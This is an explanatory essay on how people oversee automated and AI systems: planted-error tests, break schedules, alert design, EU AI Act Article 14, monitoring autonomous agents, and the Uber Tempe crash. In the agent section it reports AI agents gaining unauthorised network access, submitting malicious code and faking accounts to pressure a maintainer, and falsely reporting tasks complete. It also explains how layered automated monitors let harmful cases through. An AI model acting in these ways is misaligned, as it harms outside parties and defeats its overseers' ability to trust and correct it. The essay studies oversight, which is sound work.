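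Tests that use planted errors measure the wrong skill if people can tell that the errors are fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from one European airport. About 34 per cent of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65 per cent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for threats in bags. Screeners at that airport found 88 per cent of planted threats on average, and some of their success may have come from recognising fakes. A test that used an invented claimant would have the same problem if the claimant's file were suspiciously tidy.

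People may also find out that a test is coming. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has local staff send role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, reports that a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the local results had probably overstated their performance. TSA officials suspected that local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding role players whom the screeners would not recognise. A benefits office would have the same difficulty if the monitor's own team planted the errors.

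Organisations must also check that the tests are still running. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of US airports sent no results from threat image projection to the national database. TSA said it had switched the planted images off for long periods because some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software. It issued new procedures in October 2016, after GAO recommended that airports submit complete results.

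### How many planted errors are enough?

If a monitor catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. For larger samples, a standard approximation gives the number of planted errors needed:

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / w²

Here p is the expected hit rate and w is the acceptable margin of error on either side, at 95 per cent confidence. With an expected hit rate of 80 per cent, the office would need:

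| Margin of error | Planted errors | Time at one per working day |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 62 | 3 months |
| ±5 percentage points | 246 | 1 year |
| ±3 percentage points | 683 | nearly 3 years |

These numbers hold only if each result is independent and planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The false alarm rate is much easier to estimate, because caseworkers already check every claim the monitor flags and nearly all the unflagged claims are correct.

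Small samples make monthly pass marks unreliable. Suppose the office plants 20 errors a month and sends a monitor for retraining if she catches fewer than 14. A monitor with a true hit rate of 80 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of failing in any month, so she would fail about once a year through bad luck. One with a true hit rate of 60 per cent would still pass in a quarter of months. Combining several months' results before deciding would be fairer to the first monitor and more likely to identify the second.

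Drills for faults in the whole system take more effort, so the office might run only one a month. Even if the analyst noticed all twelve in a year, her true hit rate could still be as low as 78 per cent. But each drill also shows how long she took, whether the hold worked, and whether the caseworker answered within thirty minutes, so even one drill can reveal a problem worth fixing, such as a failed telephone call.

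### Training people on failures

Planted errors can also be used for training. The office could replay the day when blank income fields produced generous awards, let the analyst decide when to hold payments, and then show her when the evidence first crossed a threshold. AESIA recommends that organisations assess what people have learned from training, and in its insulin pump example it calls for particular attention when the data or the model changes. An analyst trained on the faults of an earlier version may not recognise those of a new one.

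There is less evidence that such training has a lasting effect. Becker and colleagues measured detection while planted targets were still appearing, so their results are better evidence for a continuing programme than for a one-day course. Germany's yearly test of technical supervisors' helpers, which uses simulated malfunctions, is sensible, but its existence does not show that it improves their work.

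Organisations often do not measure the effect of training either. After undercover tests at US checkpoints in 2015, TSA gave its screeners an eight-hour course on threats, procedures and the limits of their equipment. GAO found that TSA asked trainees what they thought of some courses, tested their knowledge after others and, for a few, followed up on their behaviour at work, but did not measure whether training improved the agency's results. The benefits office could compare hit rates on planted errors before and after a course, using different errors each time so that the analyst could not remember the answers.

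### Shifts and breaks

Some regulations call for very frequent breaks, every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. These rules are based mostly on laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, and field evidence does not clearly support them.

The largest field study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), followed 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not fall as they read 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 per cent at the start of a session to 3.24 per cent at the 200th case, because they raised fewer false alarms.

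Other field studies disagree with one another. In Norway, radiologists' cancer detection fell by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases of a session, though their false alarms fell by more. A study of baggage screeners found no difference in the share of planted threats detected between 20-minute sessions and sessions of up to an hour that screeners could interrupt when they wanted. According to the review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, much of the evidence on how long people should work without a break appears contradictory.

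The mammogram experts worked at their own pace and had to decide every case. The caseworker who checks flagged claims works in much the same way, so the office has little reason to interrupt her every half hour. The analyst's job is closer to Mackworth's clock test, because she may watch for hours while nothing happens. Having her swap with a colleague every half hour would be a reasonable precaution, but the case for it rests on laboratory experiments and practice in other jobs.

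The office could not easily settle the matter with its own tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 80 to 70 per cent, it would need about 290 planted errors under each shift pattern. Planting one a day would take more than two years. Several benefits offices could pool their results and finish sooner.

### Alerts and the number of systems

The number of false alerts depends heavily on how many figures the dashboard checks. Suppose it checks 20 and raises an alert when any of them is more than two standard deviations from its average. If the figures vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the analyst will get at least one false alert on 61 per cent of normal days. At three standard deviations, she will get one on about 5 per cent of days, or 13 a year, but she will miss smaller faults. The office can set tight limits for figures that signal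 serious harm and looser ones for the rest.

Alerts should be worded to save the analyst work. An analyst who reads "Approvals 95 per cent, limit 90: hold payments and call the duty caseworker" knows what has happened and what to do. The emails that Knight's staff ignored lacked that information. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where collision alerts relieve controllers of some scanning but require them to work out why an alert went off and whether it is genuine. This is practical advice, and they do not measure how much a better alert helps.

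How many systems one person can watch depends mainly on how much attention each one needs. Suppose each system raises five alerts in an eight-hour day, at random times, and each alert takes an average of 20 minutes to investigate. A monitor with two systems is busy 42 per cent of the time, and by a standard queueing formula an alert waits about 14 minutes on average before she can start on it. With four systems she is busy 83 per cent of the time, and the average wait rises to 100 minutes. She would often miss a 30-minute deadline, which a manager who looked only at her free time might not realise.

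Even this estimate is too optimistic if the systems share a data feed, because they may all fail together. The formula also ignores the attention that monitoring requires when there are no alerts. In air traffic control, supervisors merge quiet sectors of airspace and split busy ones instead of relying on a fixed number. A company with several monitors could likewise move systems between them during the day, if each monitor knew the systems she might receive.

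### Checklists and behavioural tests

The benefits office may also have to prove to a regulator that its oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe possible methods, from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the monitor has had adequate training and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, monitors would watch the system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors they caught and whether they intervened correctly.

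Checklists require few resources, but an office can pass one without being able to stop a bad payment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act (2025)*, which matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, includes two checks that illustrate the problem. The first is to confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time, which an auditor can test by pressing the override button. The second is to assess whether people can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, but it doesn't explain how the auditor should assess this.

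An experiment produces better evidence than a checklist, but it requires people who know how to design one, and its results may not carry over to another office. Langer and colleagues also say there is no settled answer to how often it should be repeated. A software update or a new monitor could make last year's result obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, such as by adding an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. For the benefits office, planted claims and monthly drills would be a middle course that costs less than a formal study.

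Even a good measurement would not settle whether the office complies, because there is no agreed standard for "effective" oversight. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of planted errors, the office can call that a success, while a claimants' charity can object to the 20 per cent missed. Whether 80 per cent is enough should depend on how much harm the missed errors do. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it did as the best possible option. The office can guard against this by recording its target hit rate and response times, with reasons, before it sees the results.

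### Can anyone test for awareness of automation bias?

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that putting a warning in the manual is not enough. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they argue, someone must also check whether the warning worked, and cases of automation bias could be evidence that it did not.

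Automation bias is difficult to prove. One bad decision is rarely enough evidence, since a person can make the same mistake through ignorance or bad luck. Researchers could re-enact the work as an experiment, but this would probably cost too much and take too long for a court case. Standardised tests might eventually help. Psychologists already have one for unconscious social bias, the Implicit Association Test, but they still dispute how well it predicts behaviour, and automation bias differs from social bias in that it mainly involves attention.

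The correct answer may also be uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's fairness limit of 80 per cent, but the employer might judge the process fair. If the overseer leaves the result alone, anyone assessing whether she relied too much on the system must first decide whether the result was unfair.

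A benefits office could come closer to testing its caseworkers for automation bias, because the correct award is usually clear. It could give them similar claims with and without the system's award. If they found 18 of 20 errors when working alone but only 11 of 20 when shown a wrong award from the system, ignorance of the rules would not explain the difference. The test should also include correct awards, since Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject good outputs. However, the test measures behaviour, so a caseworker who did badly might still be aware of the bias.

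Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the most practical evidence in legal cases. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told about the bias and check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention. This would work well for an official who approved 500 claims at four seconds each. A monitor who ignores a warning may leave no record, so the office would have to log when she saw each alert and require her to record any decision to let the system run.

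## How do people monitor AI agents that act on their own?

The benefits system in the earlier examples makes one decision about each claim, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a program that runs code. Suppose the benefits authority replaces its system with an agent that reads each claim, looks up tax records, writes to the claimant's employer if the figures conflict, corrects the file and makes the award. If the agent takes 40 steps on each of 500 claims a day, a monitor working an eight-hour day has less than a second and a half to follow each of the 20,000 steps.

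She can't avoid this by checking only the awards, because an award can be right even if the agent told an employer about the claimant's illness along the way. That disclosure would appear only in the record of its steps. She may also have several agents to watch. If she checks four in turn for five minutes each, each runs unwatched for fifteen minutes at a time. She also may not understand some of their work. If an agent writes a program to compare two databases and she can't program, she has to judge the program by its results.

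### Users approve less and interrupt more

Much of the evidence on how people handle agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, a programming agent built on the company's Claude models. The rest include 998,481 individual actions sampled from agents that customers built on the same models.

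By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action, so the user reviews each decision. A user who switches to automatic approval becomes a monitor. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

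Half of all turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds, so there was often little to monitor. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes without turning to other work, and Parasuraman's volunteers missed failures when they had other work to do.

On complex tasks, the agent Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it. The most common reason, accounting for 35 per cent of its pauses, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11 per cent were to get approval before acting. These pauses help a monitor only with problems that the agent detects.

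### Were the interruptions right?

Anthropic's figures don't show whether users interrupt the right turns, because nobody counted the turns that should have been interrupted. Suppose 10 turns out of 100 went wrong and a user interrupted 9 turns. Her interruption rate is 9 per cent whether she stopped nine of the bad turns or interrupted nine harmless turns and missed all ten bad ones.

The reasons for interrupting are only slightly more informative. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others already had enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). These reasons cover about two thirds of the sample, and none separates out the cases in which someone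 stopped a harmful action.

The rise from 5 to 9 per cent may have other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so people who reached 750 sessions must have averaged nearly five a day and may have been unusual from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved, or because they were watching it less closely.

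Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting, and the researchers could not read the underlying sessions because of privacy rules. For customers' agents, Claude estimated that a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

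Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data show that many experienced users prefer monitoring to approving each action, but do not show that monitoring prevents more harm.

Letting an agent run is also unusually easy in programming, because people can test code before they release it. Anthropic expects the shift to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, no automatic test can establish that an e-mail to a claimant's employer was tactful and lawful.

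Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to measuring what users notice. They found that people often missed hidden defects in an agent's code while remaining confident. But those defects were in work the participants had requested. Users may find it harder to catch an agent doing something nobody requested, since they have no reason to look for it.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to find misbehaviour from the way users react to it, even when those users don't realise anything is wrong. For example, a user who keeps rephrasing the same request may be reacting to a fault without having identified it. The method works only if the user sees some effect of the fault. If the benefits monitor never saw the e-mail, she would have nothing to react to.

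### Does it help to know the field?

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some evidence on which kind of competence matters. It examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python would count as an expert if she could tell the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and notice if it handled a month-end case incorrectly.

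Sessions with novice users reached verified success, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time. The rate was 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, it rose from 4 per cent for novices to 15 per cent for experts. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

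A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came from the step between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the field seems nearly as useful as mastery.

These results favour domain competence over technical skill, but they are partly circular. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user, and people who correct an agent well will recover from more of its mistakes.

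An agent can also complete its task and still do something unsafe. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to write a program that finds missing clauses in contracts. The program works, but the agent has left copies of her clients' contracts on a public server. The session would count as a success, and her knowledge of contract law would not have helped her notice the copies.

Experts also have more to watch. Each instruction from an expert typically led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Reading 3,200 words takes about 13 minutes at an ordinary speed, so the users best able to recognise a mistake are the least likely to have time to read all the output.

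### Software that reads the records first

Organisations that run many agents can have software read the agents' records and pass only suspicious cases to people. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reports that OpenAI used one of its own models to review the work of its internal coding agents. In five months the model screened tens of millions of records and sent human reviewers about 1,000 moderately serious alerts, or about seven a day, which a small team can handle. It raised no alerts at the highest level.

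By October 2026, OpenAI had several layers of software in front of its human responders. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal signals, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. People come last, to intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists the product Control Room, announced in November 2026 as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

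The person at the end of such a chain no longer searches for deviations. She gets a case that software already considers suspicious, and has to answer four questions about it:

| Question | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Did the agent do what the alert describes? | how to read the agent's record |
| Was it allowed to? | the user's instructions and the agent's permissions |
| How much harm has it done, or could it do? | the field, such as computer security or benefits law |
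| What should happen now? | which actions she can stop or undo, and who can authorise it |

Suppose an alert shows that the benefits agent sent an employer an e-mail that did not follow the approved template. The data analyst can confirm this and check the agent's permissions. A lawyer or a caseworker would need to judge whether the e-mail revealed something the employer had no right to know. Meanwhile, the analyst can block the agent's e-mail account, which takes little expertise.

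Screening also makes harmful cases more common among the records a person reviews. Suppose 10 million records include 100 harmful ones, and the software flags 90 of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. The reviewer gets about 1,090 records, and about one in twelve is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of the original records. People generally find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so she should catch a larger share of the harmful records she sees than if she were sampling the raw records.

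But the other 10 harmful records never reach her, however expert she is. If the reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the harmful cases she sees, the whole arrangement catches:

0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent

Extra layers can make this worse. If four layers each examine only what the previous one flagged, and each passes on 90 per cent of the harmful cases it receives, about 66 per cent of the harmful cases reach a person. The reviewer may also defer to the software, as radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. If a fluent automated report ends with "no harm done", the reviewer may close the case without opening the record.

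Someone therefore has to test the screening software as well as the reviewer. OpenAI tests with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Audits can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, if they include records the software did not flag.

A search can also fail because it omits relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.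 Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for 1,700 hours a year would need about 4,700 years to read all 481 million and about 90 years to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed.

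Nobody can do that work by hand, but staff found the set of transcripts the first search had left out. Catching such a gap requires knowing how the organisation set up its tests and where it keeps the records, which is a form of system competence. The wider search also relied on Claude to review the behaviour of Claude models, so the reviewer may have shared some of their blind spots.

### How people noticed the July 2026 incident

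In the same summer, an agent attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that the agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

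The institute's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a testing system through an anonymity network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Staff then reviewed 122 runs of the same test across several models. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which the institute tested in 43 runs.

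The first warning came from network traffic. A security specialist does not need to know what the agent is trying to do, or follow its steps, to see that data is going somewhere it should not. But only a review of past runs showed how far the problem extended. Because such a review comes after the harm has begun, it can only limit further damage.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security safeguards, and it acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. It has since worked on monitoring and on isolating its test systems, and Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in these tests. An agent without a connection can't attack an outside project, even if no one is monitoring it.

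### Does Article 14 assume too much control?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 of the AI Act presupposes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents. Article 14 assumes that people can follow what the system is doing in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. But agents may act faster than people can follow, work with other agents, and reach decisions in ways that nobody fully understands.

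They also doubt two of the usual remedies. An emergency switch with set triggers works only if someone has foreseen those triggers, which is difficult when an agent enters new situations. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

The argument about reversal is the stronger of the two. A person can press a stop button without having listed the triggers in advance, as long as she notices the problem in time. But stopping the agent can't undo the effects of an e-mail that an employer has already read.

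Irreversible actions may be rare enough to handle separately. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the benefits agent's 20,000 daily steps, 160 would be irreversible. At three minutes each, one official could approve all of them in an eight-hour day while the monitor watched the rest. The benefits agent's share could be much higher, since almost half of Anthropic's sample was software work, whereas this agent sends many irreversible e-mails to employers.

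Stopping an agent in time is still hard when no single action looks wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A monitor would question the order for live fish, but a discount on one cube looks like ordinary trade, and the total loss from such discounts shows only in the accounts.

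The Act requires providers to design their systems for oversight and specify measures for deployers, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out those measures. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but in their view this duty may not extend to setting up complex oversight. That reading is open to challenge, because the duty to follow the instructions would seem to cover any measure the provider has written into them.

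Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so many agents fall outside it. An agent that decides benefit claims is covered, but an ordinary programming assistant usually isn't. For covered agents, oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, which leaves room for methods other than watching every step.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

One such method is to put more of the human effort into the time before the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that intervening in each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while watching only the totals is too coarse to prevent some harms. They want the person in charge to write down in advance the conditions under which the agent works. They call this document a normative agenda, and it has four kinds of content. For the benefits agent it might include:

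| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | decide claims correctly, and put urgent hardship before speed elsewhere |
| Authorisation boundaries | read tax records, but write to employers only with the claimant's consent |
| Considerations to weigh | protect claimants' privacy, and avoid leaving families without money |
| Escalation triggers | call a caseworker if two rules conflict or the type of claim is new |

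The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, a person inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts the next round. The triggers bring people back in while the agent is running, so the proposal adds to live monitoring rather than replacing it.

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary. But over a week, it disproportionately declines students' requests, because they tend to come at short notice. The professor would object to that pattern, but she wouldn't find it in any single refusal.

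Suppose the agent declined 12 of 15 requests from students and 18 of 60 from everyone else. A weekly table showing refusal rates of 80 and 30 per cent would make the problem obvious even to someone who knew nothing about universities. But someone first has to think of counting students separately, which is easier if they know that supervising students is part of a professor's job.

The proposal also sets technical requirements. Revisions to the agenda must change the agent's behaviour before the next inspection. Inspectors must be able to read the records and see patterns across many actions. A system that produced a million correct justifications would still fail if no human could read them. The proposal cites a study of working agents, some of which reported that a task was complete when it was not, so inspectors can't rely on an agent's own summary. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations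 should postpone using high-risk agents that can't meet these requirements.

They argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. For example, readable records would help people monitor the system, and triggers would help them intervene. This partly answers Gardhouse and colleagues, since nobody has to follow every step in real time. But it doesn't answer their point about emergency switches, because escalation triggers also have to be specified in advance.

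### Who notices when the limits are wrong?

Suppose the benefits agenda lets the agent write to employers with the claimant's consent, but nobody thought to forbid it from naming the benefit. The agent asks an employer to confirm the income of an employee "who has applied for disability support". The employee had agreed to an income check but had not told her employer that she was ill. The agent has stayed within its boundaries and set off no trigger, so the monitor sees nothing unusual.

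Baum and colleagues expect such gaps. They don't think anyone can write a complete agenda, and they rely on inspection to reveal what is missing. But inspection can fail if people skip it or do it carelessly. They acknowledge that documented agendas and regular inspections could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. Their safeguards would make this illusion easier to identify but would not rule it out. They also don't say how many records people can inspect before becoming less vigilant.

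An inspector who reads an agent's records must still notice problems, but she works under better conditions than a live monitor because she can take her time, choose which records to read and group similar cases. However, she sees e-mails only after the agent has sent them.

A monitor's domain competence largely determines how much she has to read. Suppose the agent reveals too much in one case out of 50, and that a caseworker reading the record of such a case has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the problem, while a data analyst has a 30 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one example in a random sample, the caseworker would need to read 165 records and the analyst 498. At ten minutes each, that is about 28 hours for the caseworker and 83 for the analyst.

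Setting limits in advance therefore changes when the authority needs its experts. The analyst can respond to the triggers during the day, but experts in benefits law and privacy have to write the agenda and inspect the results.

The person affected by an agent's mistake may be the first to notice it. A claimant whose employer suddenly asks about her illness knows that something went wrong, perhaps weeks before an inspector reaches her file. Baum and colleagues want the people an agent affects to be able to challenge what it did, and point out that this takes recognised standing and resources as well as readable records. In the benefits office, her complaint has to reach someone who can change the agenda as well as apologise for the e-mail.

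## Who answers when a monitor misses a failure?

A complaint may get a wrong decision corrected, but it doesn't settle who is to blame or who has to pay. In one unusually well-documented case, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recordings of what the car detected, what its software planned and where the person monitoring it was looking.

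### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing. The car was approaching at about 70 kilometres an hour. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
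| 5.6 | radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle | has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | the software classes her as an unknown object, a vehicle and then a bicycle | looking down |
| 1.5 | the software plans to steer around an unknown object | looking down |
| 1.2 | the software finds a bicycle directly ahead and holds back from braking for one second | looking down, then up |
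| 0.2 | an alert sounds and the software begins a gentle slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | the automation disengages | turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

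The car had two ways of braking in an emergency, but neither kept it from hitting Herzberg. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

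Uber's software could also brake, but its designers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it waited a second after detecting an emergency. If it could then no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

### A qualified operator who wasn't watching

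Vasquez spent about a third of the drive on public roads looking down towards the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a second phone.

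She had domain competence, since she could drive and had a valid licence. She had also completed three weeks of training, which included practice with dummy pedestrians. She had system competence too, since she knew the car's limits and had supervised it on that route 73 times. The Board found that her licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

Earlier in the same trip, she had responded to a timely warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

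According to the Board, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is not much time, since drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of 2.72 seconds after an alert. But Vasquez was supposed to have her foot over the brake, and even late braking would have slowed the car before it hit Herzberg.

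The Board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that researchers have observed in people who supervise reliable machines. This explains only part of her behaviour. The programme began playing a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply drifted after a long, dull watch. She may have learned from 73 uneventful trips that she could watch a programme without consequences.

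### What the company decided

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then had one operator do both jobs, using a tablet for the notes. This let Uber run more cars with the same staff. The Board accepted that the tablet made note-taking simpler, but the operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road. She also no longer had a colleague with her who could have spotted a hazard or told her to put her phone away.

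Uber had a camera pointing at every operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The Board found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The Board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a second person back in each car, Volvo's emergency braking left on, and a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several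 seconds.

Prosecutors charged only one of these parties. The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, so another county's office reviewed the case. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office did not explain its reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so we cannot tell whether prosecutors considered Uber's decisions blameless or just too difficult to prosecute. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*.

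Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The prosecutor argued that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually with a single employee in the car.

### The moral crumple zone

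Before Vasquez's plea, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used the crash to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

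Technical standards can also steer blame towards the operator. According to Elish, an aircraft's certified autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the only remaining fault is the pilot's. In Tempe, Uber's software likewise worked as designed when it withheld braking.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took the blame. Elish suggests this was because investigators had months to find the software error before the public heard about it, and because the technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong.

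If this is right, a dashboard can help a monitor but also expose her to blame. Suppose the benefits monitor's screen shows approvals at 95 per cent for six hours and she does nothing. Anyone can understand a screenshot of that figure, but it takes much longer to discover that the provider had sent her forty false alerts that week, or that her manager had reprimanded her for the last pause.

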